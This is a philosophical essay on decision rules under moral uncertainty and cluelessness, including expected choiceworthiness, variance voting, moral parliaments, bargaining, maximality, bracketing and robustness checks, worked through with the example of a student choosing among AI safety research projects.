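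The main argument for the rule is that people already treat factual uncertainty this way. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is sure it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter morally. If moral and factual doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

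Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think the analogy with gambling is weaker than it looks, because a gambler can count every outcome in dollars, whereas moral views may have no common unit. They also find it more natural to look for a good compromise between moral views than for the best bet on which one is true.

Small changes in the inputs would also reverse the student's answer. If credence in the catastrophe view rose from 0.65 to 0.70, the carry-over test would score slightly higher than the audit. The exchange rate matters as much. If one catastrophe point is worth *k* present-harm points, the audit scores 0.65*k* + 2.8 and the carry-over test scores 2.9*k*, so the carry-over test scores higher once *k* exceeds 1.24.

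The training method scores *k* + 0.35, which is not the highest of the three at any exchange rate. The student can therefore reject it without deciding how to weigh catastrophe against discrimination. A change in the student's factual beliefs could alter this result. On the catastrophe view, the method scores higher than the carry-over test if the probability that alignment research lowers the risk rises above 0.78.

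### Comparing units between moral theories

The figure of 1.24 is useful only if *k* has a true value, and there is a serious argument that it doesn't. A moral view can imply that the gap between two options is twice the gap between two others. But multiplying all its scores by ten leaves its ranking of every option and every gamble unchanged, so its unit is arbitrary, like the size of a degree on a thermometer. Makins calls this the Scale Problem in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, and distinguishes it from the Reference Problem, which arises when two theories mean different things by moral value and so share no quantity to convert.

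Two theories can agree on a case without giving us a common unit for comparing them. Utilitarianism and *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, both hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. But suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the benefit is 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, an exchange rate of nine to one. For a 64-year-old, it is 9 and about 0.54, or roughly seventeen to one, so the same method gives two incompatible rates.

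But other comparisons seem easy. If two theories differ only on whether animals count, a human life is presumably worth the same on both. MacAskill and colleagues use such cases to argue that theories can sometimes be compared, but that the scores alone can't settle the comparison because the reasons behind a view also matter. Their example is another Sophie, who used to value her family above strangers and now values everyone equally. She may have decided that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter more. She would rank her options the same way in either case, but more is at stake if she decided that strangers matter more.

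Similarly, the student might hold the present-harm view because they have come to discount speculative disasters, or because they have learned how badly discrimination damages people's lives. The second reason makes the audit more valuable relative to the carry-over test.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating these as different theories and spreading credence over them. If the student does this carelessly, the result can depend on which unit they hold fixed. Suppose they think a catastrophe point is equally likely to be worth half a present-harm point or three. The average is 1.75, and the carry-over test scores higher than the audit, 5.08 to 3.94. But on the same beliefs, a present-harm point is worth either two catastrophe points or a third of one. That averages 1.17, and the audit scores higher, 3.92 to 2.90.

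MacAskill and colleagues defend a solution in which choiceworthiness has an absolute size, as mass does, so that each view's stakes have a place on one universal scale. The student would then have to say which view's stakes they are unsure about, and the two calculations would describe different beliefs. But the proposal doesn't supply the numbers, so people must rely on intuitions about cases and on argument, as elsewhere in ethics. A student who can't put a figure on *k* can at least ask whether it is clearly above or below 1.24.

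### Giving each view an equal say

If two views have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend *variance voting*. For each view, the student subtracts the average score of the available options and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The rescaled scores all have the same spread, and the student averages them by credence:

V(A) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × (CWᵢ(A) − meanᵢ) / SDᵢ

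On the catastrophe view, the mean is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.52. On the present-harm view, they are 3 and 3.56. The final scores are −0.54 for the training method, −0.08 for the audit and 0.61 for the carry-over test, so the carry-over test ranks first. This is equivalent to setting *k* at 3.56 / 1.52, or about 2.3.

Equal standard deviations are justified as fair because they give equally credible views equal influence on the decision. A view that scores every option the same has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a view is from that. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed making the gap between the best and worst options the same for every view, but that gives too much influence to views that rate every option as either right or wrong. Someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying could treat a lie to a murderer as comparable to billions of lives of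 agony.

Equalising the spread also erases real differences in stakes. If the three projects scored 0.01, 0.08 and 0 on the present-harm view, so that the choice hardly mattered on that view, variance voting would still give the same result as before. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the rule is only for views with no common unit, where there is no fact about which view has more at stake. That is a fair answer, but the student must first decide whether the views are comparable, which is the question they couldn't resolve.

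The result can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a reckless fourth project is worth −20 on the catastrophe view and 0 on the present-harm view. Adding it increases the spread of values on the catastrophe view so much that, after scaling, the differences between the other projects on that view shrink, and the audit now ranks above the carry-over test. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this sensitivity because the alternative is to scale each view over every conceivable option, which nobody can do.

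The student must also choose whether to average over the facts before or after rescaling. The scores above come from averaging first. MacAskill and colleagues point out that, with this order, losing confidence in a hypothesis that favours an option can perversely move that option into first place. They tentatively prefer to rescale the outcomes before averaging. The catastrophe view then has six outcomes, from −12 to 10, with a probability-weighted standard deviation of 6.46. The audit now scores highest at 0.36, ahead of the carry-over test at −0.08 and the training method at −0.28.

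### Votes and delegates

A student who distrusts all these numbers might give each worldview a vote weighted by its credence. With the three original worldviews, the audit beats the training method by 0.60 to 0.40 because it is better on Views 2 and 3. The carry-over test beats the audit by 0.65 to 0.35. But the training method beats the carry-over test by 0.75 to 0.25 because it is better on View 1 and very slightly better on View 3. So whichever project the student picks, a majority of the weighted vote favors another.

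Merging Views 1 and 2 removes the circle, and the carry-over test then wins both its contests by 0.65 to 0.35. But the catastrophe view now has a majority, so it would win every vote on which the two moral views disagreed.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) try to keep voting while protecting minority views. They develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a person imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

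Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 35% of the votes has a 35% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions, because it might lose the draw. To avoid acting on an option with very little support, they add a step that no real parliament could use. The imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

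In the student's parliament, 65 delegates hold the catastrophe view and 35 hold the present-harm view. If they can't agree, there is a 65% chance that the carry-over test is chosen and a 35% chance that the audit is. This gamble is worth 3.25 on the catastrophe view and 2.8 on the present-harm view. The training method is worth less than the gamble on both views, so neither group would gain by accepting it as a compromise.

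Suppose the student thinks of a fourth project, which is to develop a method for detecting when a model hides the real basis of its decisions and try it out on hiring software. If this project is worth 4 on the catastrophe view and 5 on the present-harm view, every delegate prefers it to the lottery. A follower of My Favourite Theory would still choose the carry-over test, because it is worth 0.46 more on one view. The most useful lesson a student can take from the parliament is probably to look for a project that every delegate prefers to the lottery.

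Over a series of decisions, voting circles can return when three or more moral views have delegates. If the parliament takes each decision separately, the delegates also can't give way on something minor now in exchange for something important later. Considering a lifetime of decisions together would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord settle for using common sense to choose how many decisions to consider at once.

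### Dividing resources and striking deals

A donor who is unsure which moral view is right can divide their money according to their credence in each. If they have 60% credence in one view and 40% in another, they can give 60% of the money to the cause that is best on the first view and 40% to the cause that is best on the second. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this rule Proportionality and point out that large philanthropic donors already do something like it. A donor who maximised expected choiceworthiness would usually give everything to one cause.

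A student could also spend 65% of a doctorate on the carry-over test and 35% on the audit. If results were proportional to effort, the split would be worth 3.25 and 2.8 on the two moral views, the same as the lottery. But results seldom are, and a student who completes only a third of an audit may find nothing. A funder with fifty grants can use this rule much more easily than a student with one thesis.

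Splitting the student's time by the original worldviews would be a worse mistake. The student would spend 40% of it on the training method, 25% on the carry-over test and 35% on the audit. On View 2, the training method would do more harm than the other two could offset, and the total would be −3.95.

Efforts to serve different moral views can also cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is evenly split between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is bad. If she divides her savings between fertility treatment and contraception, she achieves nothing on either view. She could instead fund malaria nets, which are her second choice on both views.

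Their remedy starts with the proportional split and then allows deals. Each moral view has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources. The representatives agree to a different plan only if each of them does better under it. When several plans qualify, they choose the one that maximises the product of their gains, a rule from the mathematician John Nash:

(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))

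Here *a* is the proposed plan and *d* is what happens without a deal. In Jane's case, both views value *d* at 0 and the nets at 3, so the product is 9 and all the money goes to nets.

When a choice can't be divided, each representative holds a lottery ticket instead of a share. With the student's three original projects, no deal improves on the lottery for both representatives. Kaczmarek and colleagues then allow either drawing lots or choosing the option most likely to win, which is the carry-over test. If the student adds the project on hidden reasons, the representatives gain 0.75 and 2.2 and agree on it.

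Multiplying one view's scores by any positive number multiplies every product by the same number, so the winner stays the same and the views' scores don't need a common unit.

Its main weakness is that the answer depends on how many decisions the student considers together. If a student chooses only a doctoral topic, the present-harm representative may get nothing. If the student also decides how to spend one day a week on outside work, the two representatives can trade, with one getting the thesis and the other the weekly day. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt think it is arbitrary to consider anything less than a whole life's decisions together. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should include whatever they can decide now. That is workable for a student, who would consider the thesis and the weekly day together but leave out a job ten years away.

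### One student, two descriptions

The student has the same beliefs in both columns below. The columns differ only in whether the student counts three worldviews or two moral views, one of which contains the factual doubt.

| Rule | Three worldviews | Two moral views |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Training method | Carry-over test |
| Majority votes between pairs | No winner | Carry-over test |
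| Expected choiceworthiness, *k* = 1 | Audit | Audit |
| Variance voting, facts averaged first | Audit | Carry-over test |
| Bargaining, most likely option | Training method | Carry-over test |
| Dividing time by credence | 40% training method, 35% audit, 25% carry-over test | 65% carry-over test, 35% audit |

Only expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer in both columns. Under every other rule, the student has to separate moral from factual doubt first, and the right-hand column is the one to trust. Treating rival moral views equally makes some sense because no experiment can show which is correct, but rival forecasts of how companies will behave deserve weight only in proportion to the evidence for them. Giving a doubtful forecast its own delegates, as if it were a moral view, can give it more weight than the evidence supports.

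The training method does not appear in the right-hand column. It did well in the left-hand column only because View 1 had the most credence of the three, while people who share that view's moral aim were divided over whether the project would help.

### A small credence in enormous stakes

When a rule takes account of stakes, a very improbable view can determine which option it favors if that view assigns high enough stakes. Suppose the student gives 0.1% credence to a view on which the training method is worth 10,000 points. That adds 10 points to the method's expected choiceworthiness, bringing it to about 11.3, well above the audit's. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism* or *swamping*.

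The catastrophe view could have the same effect. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the expected number of future people is at least in the tens of trillions, compared with about 7 billion alive when they wrote. If catastrophe points therefore count a thousand times as much, the carry-over test beats the audit for anyone with more than 0.23% credence in the catastrophe view. Even a student who was 99.7% sure that present harms matter most would have to do the carry-over test.

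MacAskill and colleagues mostly defend the calculation. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have dealt with that possibility by pretending that the end of the world would be less bad. They think the real difficulty is how to treat tiny probabilities of huge outcomes, which is just as hard when the uncertainty is purely factual. They are right about this, but they don't solve the student's problem.

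Capping the stakes would stop an unlikely view from dominating the decision just because its stakes are enormous, but it leads to strange advice for anyone close to the cap. The parliament and the bargaining method avoid the problem more naturally. In the parliament, a view with 0.1% credence gets one delegate in a thousand, whether the stakes under that view are ten points or ten million.

These methods achieve that by accepting other problems. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any approach to decisions under uncertainty must do at least one of three things: let tiny chances of huge outcomes take over, be too timid about pursuing large gains, or sometimes rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

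Makins would average how much a person would want an option if each theory were true, rather than how much value each theory assigns to it. A person's desires need not grow a thousandfold when the stakes do, so an extreme theory has less influence on the result. The drawback is that someone who cares little about morality can discount a demanding theory simply by not caring about it.

The student has a more practical reason to resist. At 0.1% credence in the 10,000-point view, the training method wins, but at 0.01% it scores about 2.35 and loses to the audit. Nobody can tell those two credences apart by reflection, so the student can't use the calculation to choose.

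### When a view forbids an act

Some moral views forbid certain acts regardless of their benefits. Suppose the student gives some credence to one that forbids any work on AI models stronger than today's. The carry-over test, as planned, would violate that ban.

Under My Favourite Theory, the student follows the ban if it belongs to the view they find most likely and ignores it otherwise. Under expected choiceworthiness, the student must give a forbidden act a score, and the obvious score is minus infinity. Any credence above zero in the ban would then rule out the carry-over test. But the student should also have some tiny credence in a view that forbids leaving such dangers uninvestigated, which would give the other projects minus infinity as well. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that infinite scores stop the rule from recommending anything.

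One proposal is to treat the ban as a ranking that doesn't measure how much better one project is than another. Permitted projects share first place, the forbidden one comes last, and the student rescales the ranks as in variance voting. If the student averages over the uncertain facts first, the audit overtakes the carry-over test once credence in the ban reaches about 25%, so at lower credence the ban counts but doesn't decide the choice.

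Dividing time in proportion to credence doesn't work here, because a student who spends a tenth of their time on forbidden work has still broken the ban. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person with 90% credence that it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley and 10% credence that it is right, since it would save two others. The person can't divide the act of pushing. If they draw lots, they have a 10% chance of killing him, which one of the three philosophers finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". If they instead choose the option most likely to be right, they don't push. However, that rule would also override a ban with only 10% credence if no deal were possible.

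A researcher can often find a substitute that breaks no ban and gives up little. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, which favours the pie, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. She splits the rest between a view on which the welfare of pigs also counts (30%) and one on which the welfare of both pigs and clams does (10%). She would eat the pie if she followed her most likely view, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. The student might find a similar compromise by running the carry-over test on two models that companies have already released, one much stronger than the other. That would give weaker evidence about future systems, but it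 would respect the ban.

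## Theory: choosing when the effects themselves cannot be estimated

To average over the facts, the student needed a probability that alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and used 0.615. That figure came from made-up credences, and nobody has a reliable way to improve on it, because the answer depends on how companies, governments and other researchers will behave for decades. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*. A person is clueless about an act if they have no adequate grounds to say whether its total effects are good or bad.

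### Consequences nobody can trace

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, objects that consequentialism can't guide anyone, because it counts all the consequences of an act and most of them lie in a future nobody can foresee. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with a story told by a priest in Passau, whose predecessor claimed to have saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

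Small acts have large consequences mainly by changing who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive, and everything that child goes on to do is a consequence of the good deed. A doctoral project affects many more people's lives than helping someone across the road does.

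The number of people such effects reach grows with each generation, which counts against some philosophers' hope that the effects fade. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each later effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total after 10,000 effects will on average be about 80 units from zero, and that distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

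Expected value is different, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If both stories deserve the same credence, they cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping with that of walking on. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a credence of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because they can think of ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since people sensibly use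 one whenever they treat an unfamiliar coin as 50/50.

In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) answers Lenman with the statistical argument that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can follow those patterns without tracing every effect. This argument is more reassuring about first aid or honesty than about alignment research, because alignment is a young field and nobody has yet seen how its largest effects turn out.

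### When the reasons point both ways

Greaves thinks the serious problem is *complex* cluelessness. It arises when a person has some reasons to think an act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children's lives may increase the population, although parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. A larger population may strain the environment or speed up innovation. The arguments on each side rest on different evidence, so nobody can assume that they are symmetrical and cancel out.

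Alignment research fits this description because the case for it concerns how training methods prevent accidents, while the case against it concerns how companies decide when to release a model. Giving each side a probability of 1/2 because both have arguments would be as arbitrary as giving 1/2 to the red book. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes. Even if the boundary is blurred, the dispute about alignment is clearly a complex case.

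Greaves also points out that ordinary decisions, such as which degree to take or which job to accept, have the same structure. People find good reasons on both sides, can't weigh them exactly, and choose anyway. She suspects that either people who worry about doing good are too troubled by arbitrariness, or the three conditions don't fully explain the worry. A student who has chosen a university and a supervisor has already made such decisions without being paralysed.

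### A range in place of a number

One response is to replace the single probability with a range, as mentioned earlier for disagreements between peers. A person with *imprecise credences* keeps every probability that their evidence doesn't rule out. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes this from merely distrusting exact figures or expecting to change one's mind. The person suspends judgement within the range, so they don't favour the midpoint over any other value in it.

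Suppose the student keeps a total credence of 0.65 in Views 1 and 2, but lets the credence in View 1 be anything from 0.25 to 0.50. If *p* is the credence in View 1, the training method's expected value is

10*p* − 12(0.65 − *p*) + 0.35 × 1 = 22*p* − 7.45

and the carry-over test's is 4*p* + 1.3. The audit is worth the same on Views 1 and 2, so its expected value doesn't depend on *p*.

| Project | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.40 | *p* = 0.50 |
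|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better training method | −1.95 | 1.35 | 3.55 |
| Audit of hiring software | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Test of carry-over to stronger models | 2.30 | 2.90 | 3.30 |

The training method's expected effect changes sign at about *p* = 0.34, well inside the range. A student with these beliefs should therefore say they don't know whether the method does more good than harm, even in expectation.

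To choose, the student needs a rule that works with ranges. The *maximality rule* permits an option unless some other available option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The audit beats the carry-over test at every probability in the range, so the rule forbids the carry-over test. No project beats either the audit or the training method across the whole range, so the rule permits both.

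Strangely, the rule forbids the carry-over test and permits the training method, even though the carry-over test is better than the training method over about 94% of the range and never has a negative expected value. The rule permits the training method only because the training method beats the audit when *p* is above 0.495. If the student had ended the range at 0.49, the rule would have permitted only the audit.

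*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a general objection to maximality. The boundary between plausible and implausible probabilities is vague, so the most extreme probabilities are the most arbitrary to include, but the rule allows them to decide the outcome. *A note against the maximality rule* uses the example of a person whose credence that a pause in AI development lowers existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If the possible benefit and harm are equal in size, the expected value of a pause ranges from −0.10 to 0.30 times that size. The maximality rule permits both pausing and not pausing, although most of the range favours a pause.

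Maximality can also permit a series of choices that is bad as a whole. Adam Elga describes two bets on the same claim. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse, so anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But maximality permits a person whose credence in the claim ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 to decline each bet when it is offered, and so miss the $5, because each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range.

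Despite these faults, Mogensen thinks that nobody can rule maximality out, because the alternatives have faults too. A cautious person could choose the project whose lowest expected value in the range is highest, which is the audit at 3.45. But this means acting as if the worst estimate for each option were correct, and in some cases it requires people to pay to avoid free information. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no other option beats it *anywhere* in the range. This rule forbids all three projects. She leans towards the view that it is indeterminate which options are permitted, since this best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable in a way that choosing between two equally good things does not.

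The maximality rule permits both the audit and the training method, but the table gives the student a good reason to prefer the audit. Anywhere in the range, the student can lose at most 0.10 by choosing the audit, compared with 1.15 for the carry-over test and 5.40 for the training method.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The range from 0.25 to 0.50 is narrow enough to rule something out, but Mogensen argues that for large altruistic decisions an honest range may be too wide to do so. He compares a charity that provides mosquito nets with one that grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish cost about $7,500 on average, while 2018 estimates put the cost of saving a young child's life with nets at about $4,500. But extinction would matter so much that even a minute effect on its probability could outweigh the lives saved, and nobody knows whether nets raise or lower that probability.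 Someone who cares only about the total good and follows maximality therefore need not prefer the nets. Mogensen expects work aimed directly at the far future, including work on AI risk, to face the same difficulty, because there is so little evidence that it succeeds. He is still inclined to believe that the nets are better, but says he lacks a theory that explains why.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises a more radical argument, which has led some people to change jobs. It concerns *unawareness*, which means that nobody has thought of many of the possible consequences, and people picture others only vaguely, such as "humans settle other planets". To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, a person needs some reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find that it has the higher expected value. DiGiovanni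 argues that people understand consequences across the whole future too coarsely to have such a reason, and concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody grounds to prefer any act to any other.

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the balance of unknown effects is no reason to treat them as equally likely to be good or bad and assume they cancel. Discovering one new effect, on this argument, would also change what a person should think about the ones still undiscovered. In the three-project example, the audit's lead over the carry-over test is only 0.15 at its smallest. If unknown effects might favour the carry-over test by more than that, the audit no longer beats it throughout, and maximality permits all three projects.

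Richard Ngo's stronger objection is that people also face unawareness in everyday decisions, and they are presumably not clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that a decision becomes hopeless only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, whereas in familiar settings people understand what produces the results and have a history of success. This reply is reasonable, but it makes cluelessness a matter of degree, and a doctoral project lies somewhere in the middle. The student can find out within a few years whether a company changed its hiring software after an audit, but can't find out how the project will affect the next thousand years.

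Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't undermine other reasons for acting. DiGiovanni says that honesty and compassion still matter to a person who is clueless about total consequences. A student could choose the audit because job applicants are being treated unfairly now, without claiming that the audit makes the future better overall.

### Setting aside what cannot be weighed

Many people would say that the nets are better because they save lives, and that effects nobody can assess should be left out of the decision. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to turn this intuition into a theory. In *bottom-up bracketing*, a person comparing two options sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else.

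A slightly altered version of their charity example shows the method. Nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, and a wish is worth 1 to a child who is ill. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor pays for nets. The wish is then worth 6 in total, while the nets are worth anything from −60 to 30. For future people alone, the wish is worth 5 and the nets are worth from −70 to 20, so it is unclear which is better for them. Without them, the nets win by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3, but then the nets could never be better for future people, and there would be no reason to set those people aside.)

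Bottom-up bracketing can reject an option that is certain to be better overall. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 point and gives 10 points to either Ben or Cara. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 points to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under A. Nobody has any idea which of them that is. Either way, B produces 20 points in total and A produces 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so the method sets them both aside and chooses A because it is better for Ann.

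Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down bracketing*, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better or the two are clearly equal. Here that group is all three people, so the method favours B. If several such groups exist and they favour different options, the method gives no answer. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the other version as a response centred on individual people. Both versions can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, though Kollin and colleagues offer a way of planning ahead that stops someone from losing value by trading in circles.

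If the student sorts effects by kind of harm, bracketing favours the audit. It is unclear whether the audit or the training method does more to prevent catastrophe, so the student sets catastrophe aside and chooses the audit because it is better against present harms. The student sets nothing aside when comparing the audit with the carry-over test, because the carry-over test is clearly better against catastrophe and the audit is clearly better against present harms. The student again chooses the audit, because its total is higher throughout the range.

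But the answer depends on how the student divides up the effects. Suppose the student splits the training method's effect on catastrophe into "fewer accidents", which is clearly good, and "earlier release of dangerous systems", which is clearly bad. Because neither part is unclear, the student can't set either aside, and again can't compare the method with the audit. Kollin and colleagues rule out this split by dividing effects by the people or places affected. They acknowledge that future people are hard to identify, since an act may change who exists, and suggest using regions of space and time instead. Bracketing is a respectable version of a common-sense idea, but it isn't yet a procedure a student can rely on.

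Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours improving the near future over trying to influence the distant one. A student who accepts bracketing would need to argue for an AI safety project by its effects over the next few years or decades.

### Projects that hold up on every view

Someone who doesn't trust even a range of credences can ignore credences and look for a *robust option*, one that does acceptably on every worldview they take seriously, even if it isn't the best option on any of them.

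The most cautious version is *maximin*, which chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst values in the original table are −12 for the training method, 1 for the audit and 0 for the carry-over test, so maximin picks the audit. Because only the worst case counts, maximin would still pick the audit if the carry-over test were worth 600 on View 1 instead of 6.

*Minimax regret* accounts for missed opportunities. A project's regret on a given view is the difference between its value and the value of the best project on that view. The student finds each project's largest regret across the views and chooses the project whose largest regret is smallest.

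| Project | Regret on View 1 | Regret on View 2 | Regret on View 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Better training method | 0 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Audit of hiring software | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Test of carry-over to stronger models | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The carry-over test therefore scores one point higher than the audit, but the audit would score higher if a catastrophe point counted for less than about 0.89 of a present-harm point.

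The student could also use a *sign screen*, which drops any project that is negative on some worldview they take seriously. The training method is worth −12 on View 2, so the screen drops it and keeps the other two. The screen needs only a plus, a minus or a zero in each cell, so the student doesn't have to estimate credences or an exchange rate. But it can't choose between the projects that remain, and it rejects a project for a trivial harm just as it would for a disaster. It also passes projects that have no effect at all.

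The result depends on whether the student applies the screen before or after minimax regret. Screening out the training method first lowers the best available value on View 1 from 10 to 6, which reduces the audit's largest regret from 9 to 5. The carry-over test's largest regret stays at 8, so minimax regret now picks the audit. Screening first seems better, since the student has little reason to regret missing a benefit that was available only from a project already ruled out as harmful.

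### Stress tests from policy analysis

Policy analysts face similar problems when they plan decades ahead. Some use *robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation. These analysts simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions instead of agreeing on a forecast. They record where the plan misses a target, look for the few conditions those failures share, and revise the plan to cope with them. They leave probabilities until last, when they ask how likely the remaining dangerous conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.

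RAND researchers used the method on a long-term water plan in Southern California. They found that the plan would do badly if rainfall dropped sharply, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The water agency could then watch for those conditions and prepare for them without first settling on a climate forecast.

A student has no simulation of the AI industry but can vary the assumptions in the table. As before, *p* runs from 0.25 to 0.50, and *k* is the number of present-harm points that one catastrophe point is worth.

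| Project | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better training method | −0.80 to 1.95 | −1.95 to 3.55 | −4.25 to 6.75 |
| Audit of hiring software | 3.13 | 3.45 | 4.10 |
| Test of carry-over to stronger models | 1.15 to 1.65 | 2.30 to 3.30 | 4.60 to 6.60 |

Suppose the student wants a project that is never more than one point behind the best. The audit misses that target only when catastrophe counts double and *p* is above about 0.31, because it does little to prevent catastrophe. The carry-over test misses it whenever catastrophe counts half, because it does nothing about present harms.

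Those weaknesses suggest a better project. The earlier project on hidden reasons, with its trial on hiring software, was worth 4 against catastrophe and 5 against present harms. If the 4 holds on both View 1 and View 2, the project scores 3.05, 4.35 and 6.95 in the three columns. It is the best of the four in the last two columns and only 0.08 behind in the first. The 4 might well be lower on View 2. Still, using one plan's weaknesses to design another is probably the most useful part of robust decision making for a student.

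### Spreading effort across worldviews

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides its money among worldviews, much like the donors described earlier, and calls this *worldview diversification*. The approach especially suits a large funder, which can use up the best opportunities in any one area. Its fiftieth grant for hiring audits will probably do less good than its first grant for something else.

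For an individual researcher, though, a second year on the same topic can often be worth more than the first, because by then they have learned the methods and built the tools.

Splitting the work can also hide a harmful part. If the student spent half the time on the training method and half on the audit, and results were proportional to effort, the expected value would range from 0.75 to 3.50. That whole range is positive, but only because the audit would offset any damage from the training method. A student who thinks the training method may be harmful gains nothing by pairing it with something good.

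The field can diversify even if each person specialises. The values in the example already subtract what other people would have done, so a project that many others are pursuing should have a lower value. A student who uses these values doesn't need to divide their own time to balance the field, but does need to know what everyone else is doing. If a hundred students read the same advice and all switch to audits, each will have overestimated the value of switching. Supervisors and funders can see such crowding sooner than an applicant can.

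### When every project fails the screen

Robustness depends on which worldviews are on the list. Suppose the student talks to a critic of the AI industry who thinks audits lend legitimacy to harmful systems. A company can advertise that its software passed an audit, and employers who might have kept human recruiters buy the software instead. On this new View 4, the audit is worth −5. The other projects also make AI products look safer than they are, so the training method is worth −3 and the carry-over test −2, and every project now fails the sign screen.

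Anyone with enough imagination can invent a View 4 that makes any project look harmful. Refusing all three doesn't help, because somebody can also find a worldview on which whatever the student does instead is harmful. DiGiovanni's point about unawareness strengthens this objection, because a project that passes the screen is robust only to the objections the student has heard of.

One reply is to let a worldview veto a project only if it is credible enough. The student might require evidence for each step in the view's account of how the project does harm, such as cases in which an audit increased sales of software that later treated applicants unfairly. A minimum credence of, say, 5% would also keep out far-fetched views. But the minimum has the same flaw as My Favourite Theory, since the result depends on how the student divides up the views. If View 4 has a credence of 8% and the student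 splits it into two equal versions, each falls below the minimum and neither can veto anything.

A failed screen is usually better treated as a reason to investigate, after which the student can weight the harm by its credence. If the student gives View 4 a credence of *q*, reduces the other credences in proportion and returns to the original estimate for View 1, the audit's expected value is 3.45 − 8.45*q*, which is positive until *q* reaches about 0.41. The carry-over test's expected value is 2.90 − 4.90*q*, which is higher than the audit's once *q* exceeds about 0.15. To choose between them, the student has to decide whether the critic has more than about a 15% chance of being right, but doesn't have to refute the critic. The student therefore needs the credences that the screen was supposed to avoid, but only has to judge whether one of them is above or below a threshold.

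The student can also change the project. The audit could be done without issuing a certificate, and the company could agree in advance that the student will publish the results even if they are bad. Suppose these terms raise the audit's value on View 4 from −5 to 1, but lower its value on View 3 from 8 to 6 because some companies refuse to take part. The new audit passes the screen on all four views, and its expected value is 2.75 − 1.75*q*. It scores higher than both the original audit and the carry-over test when the credence in View 4 is above about 10%.

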